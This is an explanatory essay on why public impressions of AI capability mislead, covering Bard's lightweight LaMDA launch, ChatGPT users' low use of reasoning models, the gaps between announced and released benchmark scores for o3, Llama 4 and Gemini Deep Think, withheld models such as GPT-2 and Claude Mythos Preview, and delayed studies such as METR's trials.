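Google chose to launch its chatbot Bard on a smaller version of LaMDA, its language model for conversation. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced Bard on 6 February 2023 in *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023). He wrote that the "lightweight model version" needed much less computing power, so Google could serve more users and collect more feedback. He did not give its size. The most advanced LaMDA that Google had described had 137 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

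Reviewers got access to Bard in March, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Slashdot reported that early users seemed underwhelmed. It quoted the YouTuber Marques Brownlee, who said Microsoft's Bing, which used GPT-4, was "way ahead", and the business professor Ethan Mollick, who found Bard less capable. The Decoder's *Google Bard gets logic update and more capable language models* reported that user comparisons mostly favoured OpenAI.

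Reviewers did not all agree. Engadget's *Google Bard AI hands-on* found Bard about as natural in conversation as Bing, and 9to5Google (2023) thought Bard's answers were easier to read. Liedtke (2023), in *Google's AI-powered Bard is put to the test*, reported that Bard answered some questions very well and got others wrong. The reviewers may have disagreed partly because they asked different questions. A smaller model trained for dialogue can chat as well as a bigger one but still be worse at problems with several steps.

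Verdict reported that Pichai was not surprised by the lukewarm response. He compared Bard to a "souped-up Civic" racing more powerful cars and said, "We clearly have more capable models." On 31 March, ten days after the first reviews, Google moved Bard to a version of PaLM, a newer model. SiliconANGLE's *Google upgrades Bard with technology from its cutting-edge PaLM language model* (2023) reported that the new Bard was supposed to be better at mathematics and multi-step prompts.

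The reviewers were right to judge Bard as Google had released it. Their reviews were weaker evidence about Google's research, because the company had stronger models that no reviewer could use. But Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had an obvious interest in saying that stronger models existed, and he published no comparison of the lightweight LaMDA with the full one. The reviews also cannot show how much of Bard's weakness was due to size, since its rivals differed in training data and later training too.

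Google's next models allowed a check of the reviewers' judgement. In May 2023 Google released PaLM 2, and the chat version available through its API entered Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It ranked below both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. The reviewers had therefore been roughly right about Google's position among chatbots, even though they had tested one of its weaker models. The check was only partial, because the version in the Arena was not the largest PaLM 2 either.

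### Which models ChatGPT's users were using

People can also underestimate AI because they never select the best version available to them. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, ChatGPT users chose from a menu of models with names such as GPT-4o and o3, only some of which reasoned at length before answering. GPT-5 came with a router that automatically chose whether to use a reasoning model for each question.

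Three days later, Sam Altman posted figures on X for the share of users who used a reasoning model each day.

| ChatGPT users | Before GPT-5 | After GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free | under 1% | 7% |
| Plus (paying) | 7% | 24% |

Before the launch, fewer than 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a typical day, almost a year after OpenAI had introduced its first. Reasoning models could perform much better than other models, as o1's results on the AIME had shown. Even after the launch, only about a quarter of Plus users used one on a given day. These figures don't measure how many people had tried one at least once, and many everyday questions don't need one.

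The quick rise suggests that default settings matter a great deal, though curiosity about a new release may explain some of it. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had removed the automatic router for free users and those on its cheapest paid plan. These users would get the faster GPT-5.2 Instant by default but could still choose a reasoning model.

Altman's figures cannot show whether people think less of AI because they use weaker models, since OpenAI did not publish what those users believed. Even if a survey found that paying customers were more impressed, the cause would be unclear. The better model might have impressed them, or they might have paid because AI already impressed them. People who use AI at work may also pay more often and know better how to get good results from it.

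Researchers could test these explanations against each other by giving a random half of a group of free users access to the strongest public model for a month. They could then ask everyone in the group which tasks they thought AI could do, and compare the answers with test results to see whether the better model had made people more accurate or just more enthusiastic.

The GPT-2 surveys come closer than the Bard reviews or Altman's figures to testing whether weak public versions lower people's estimates of AI, but they still fall well short. Kreps and McCain recruited a separate group for each model size, one after another, instead of assigning readers to sizes at random, and they asked readers about the story, not about AI. None of this evidence is causal, so the effect is plausible but unproven.

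### When a released model gets another version's score

The opposite mistake is to credit a released model with a score that a different version achieved. Three launches in 2025 made this mistake easy. For each launch, the table gives the score that drew attention and the score of the version people could use.

| Model | Test | Announced version | Released version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's o3 | ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the compute | 41% to 53%, depending on the setting |
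| OpenAI's o3 | FrontierMath | over 25% | about 10% |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | 1,417 points, 2nd place | about 1,270 points, 32nd place |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 35 out of 42 (83%) | 60.7% |

OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April. ARC Prize, which tested both versions on puzzles, reported that OpenAI had confirmed they were different models. OpenAI had adapted the released model for chat and other products, and that model used less computing power. Someone who remembered the preview's 87.5% score would have expected the released model to solve far more puzzles than it did.

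The FrontierMath comparison is less exact. OpenAI reported the higher score, and Epoch AI measured the lower one after the release. Epoch AI said OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. The gap is therefore better evidence of what a customer should expect than of how much the model had changed.

When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had earned the 1,417 points on LMArena, but it published the weights of a different version. The experimental version led the published one by about 147 points, so it would be expected to win roughly 70% of votes between the two. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human voters. That model wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis, which voters may have liked even if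 it was no better at programming or mathematics.

Developers could also test many versions on LMArena in private and publish only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If 27 equally good models each had a random error of about ten points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high, which would explain only a small part of Maverick's 147-point gap. LMArena disputed parts of the paper.

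Google was the most open of the three. When it released Deep Think to its highest-paying subscribers in August 2025, it said this was a faster version of the model that had earned a gold-medal score at the olympiad in July. In Google's own tests, the public version reached bronze level. Google gave the competition version, which could take hours to solve a problem, to a small group of mathematicians. The announcement clearly distinguished the two versions, but subscribers who had seen only the July headlines might have confused them.

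In each case the higher score was evidence of what the company could build, just as the competition result was evidence about Google's research. But the score was poor evidence of what a customer would get. People can make both mistakes at once, judging a company's research by its weakest chatbot and its paid product by a competition entry.

### Whether withholding a model makes people think more of it

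Withholding a model attracts attention and prevents most people from checking whether the attention is deserved. In 2019, The Next Web complained that headlines about GPT-2 as an AI too dangerous to release had skewed the public's view of what AI could do. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, and the researcher Matt Gardner wrote that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. OpenAI replied that it hadn't been sure whether the model was dangerous.

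The article's claim about the public is an opinion, not a survey result. Some evidence suggests that the announcement affected one small group. Solaiman and colleagues monitored online forums for signs that people planned to misuse GPT-2. They found some discussion, which they attributed to the media attention and which had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little technical understanding. Since they could not have used the full version, their interest may have come from what they had read about the model.

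Lowe gave a fair account of the theory that OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model to generate hype. News outlets prefer stories about dangerous AI, and OpenAI, then a non-profit, could expect publicity to bring in more donations. Lowe trusted OpenAI's motives because he knew many of the people there, but he admitted that outsiders had only the company's word to rely on.

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview revived the argument in 2026, with more money at stake. A sceptic can point out that Anthropic's own rules did not require the restriction, which made news around the world and gave the company privileged relationships with large customers. Anthropic may also have lost few sales, because it was short of computing capacity. On this reading, the phrase "too dangerous to release" led the public to imagine a greater advance than the published evidence could support.

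The best reply is that a company interested only in publicity could more easily have described the same dangers and sold the model to everyone. Anthropic let partners and government testers examine the model, and they could have contradicted its claim. The UK institute's result on its own network range and the patches for real flaws support at least part of that claim, and neither depends on the decision to withhold the model.

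Both readings can be partly right, because a real advance can still receive exaggerated coverage. Withholding a model is evidence of its capability only if the company would probably have released a weaker one. For example, a reader might think there is a 20% chance that a new model is a major advance in hacking, and that the company would withhold such a model 90% of the time. If the company would withhold an ordinary model only 10% of the time, the news should raise the reader's estimate to 69%. If cost, competition and publicity would lead it to withhold an ordinary model 45% of the time, the estimate should rise only to 33%. These percentages are invented, and outsiders have seen too few withheld models to estimate the real ones well.

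Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether people overreact. They could show everyone the same description of a model and samples of its output, tell a random half that its developer had withheld it as too dangerous, and ask both halves what it could do. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure the effect of the announcement alone. Comparing public opinion before and after the Mythos launch would not isolate that effect, because people also read about the flaws the model had found.

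### Old models in new papers

Academic studies can keep an old model in public discussion long after its developer has replaced it. Kreps and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-2 between July and October 2019, but their paper appeared online on 20 November 2020, five months after OpenAI began offering GPT-3. The paper found that people largely could not tell GPT-2's stories from human ones. This finding still mattered because a stronger model would probably be at least as convincing. Kreps and McCain warned readers elsewhere that GPT-3 was "orders of magnitude more powerful".

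A delay in publishing a study misleads readers more when the study reports a failure. In July 2025, METR published a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. They had worked between February and June, mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic had released the Claude 4 models before the results came out. METR warned that the result might not apply to later systems, but someone who read only a headline saying that AI slows programmers down would not learn when the trial took place.

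METR began a second trial that August. In February 2026 it estimated that programmers who had also taken part in the first now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. It considered the figure unreliable because some programmers had declined to submit tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The change between trials may reflect better models, more practice with the tools or a different selection of tasks, so the two trials don't measure the effect of newer models alone.

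Researchers often have good reasons to use an older or smaller model. It costs less, its weights may be public, and nobody can change it halfway through the experiment. Peer review then delays publication by months. None of this makes a paper wrong about the model it tested, but the title or abstract can mislead readers if it refers only to "AI" or "large language models" and leaves the model's name and date to the methods section.

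A reader can correct for some of the delay by checking which version the researchers used, when they tested it and whether it could reason or use tools. A success usually remains good evidence about later models from the same developer, though not always about cheaper ones. A failure has to be retested on the newer model. If that model is withheld, only the developer and those it gives access can test it, and everyone else may have to cite a paper about its predecessor.
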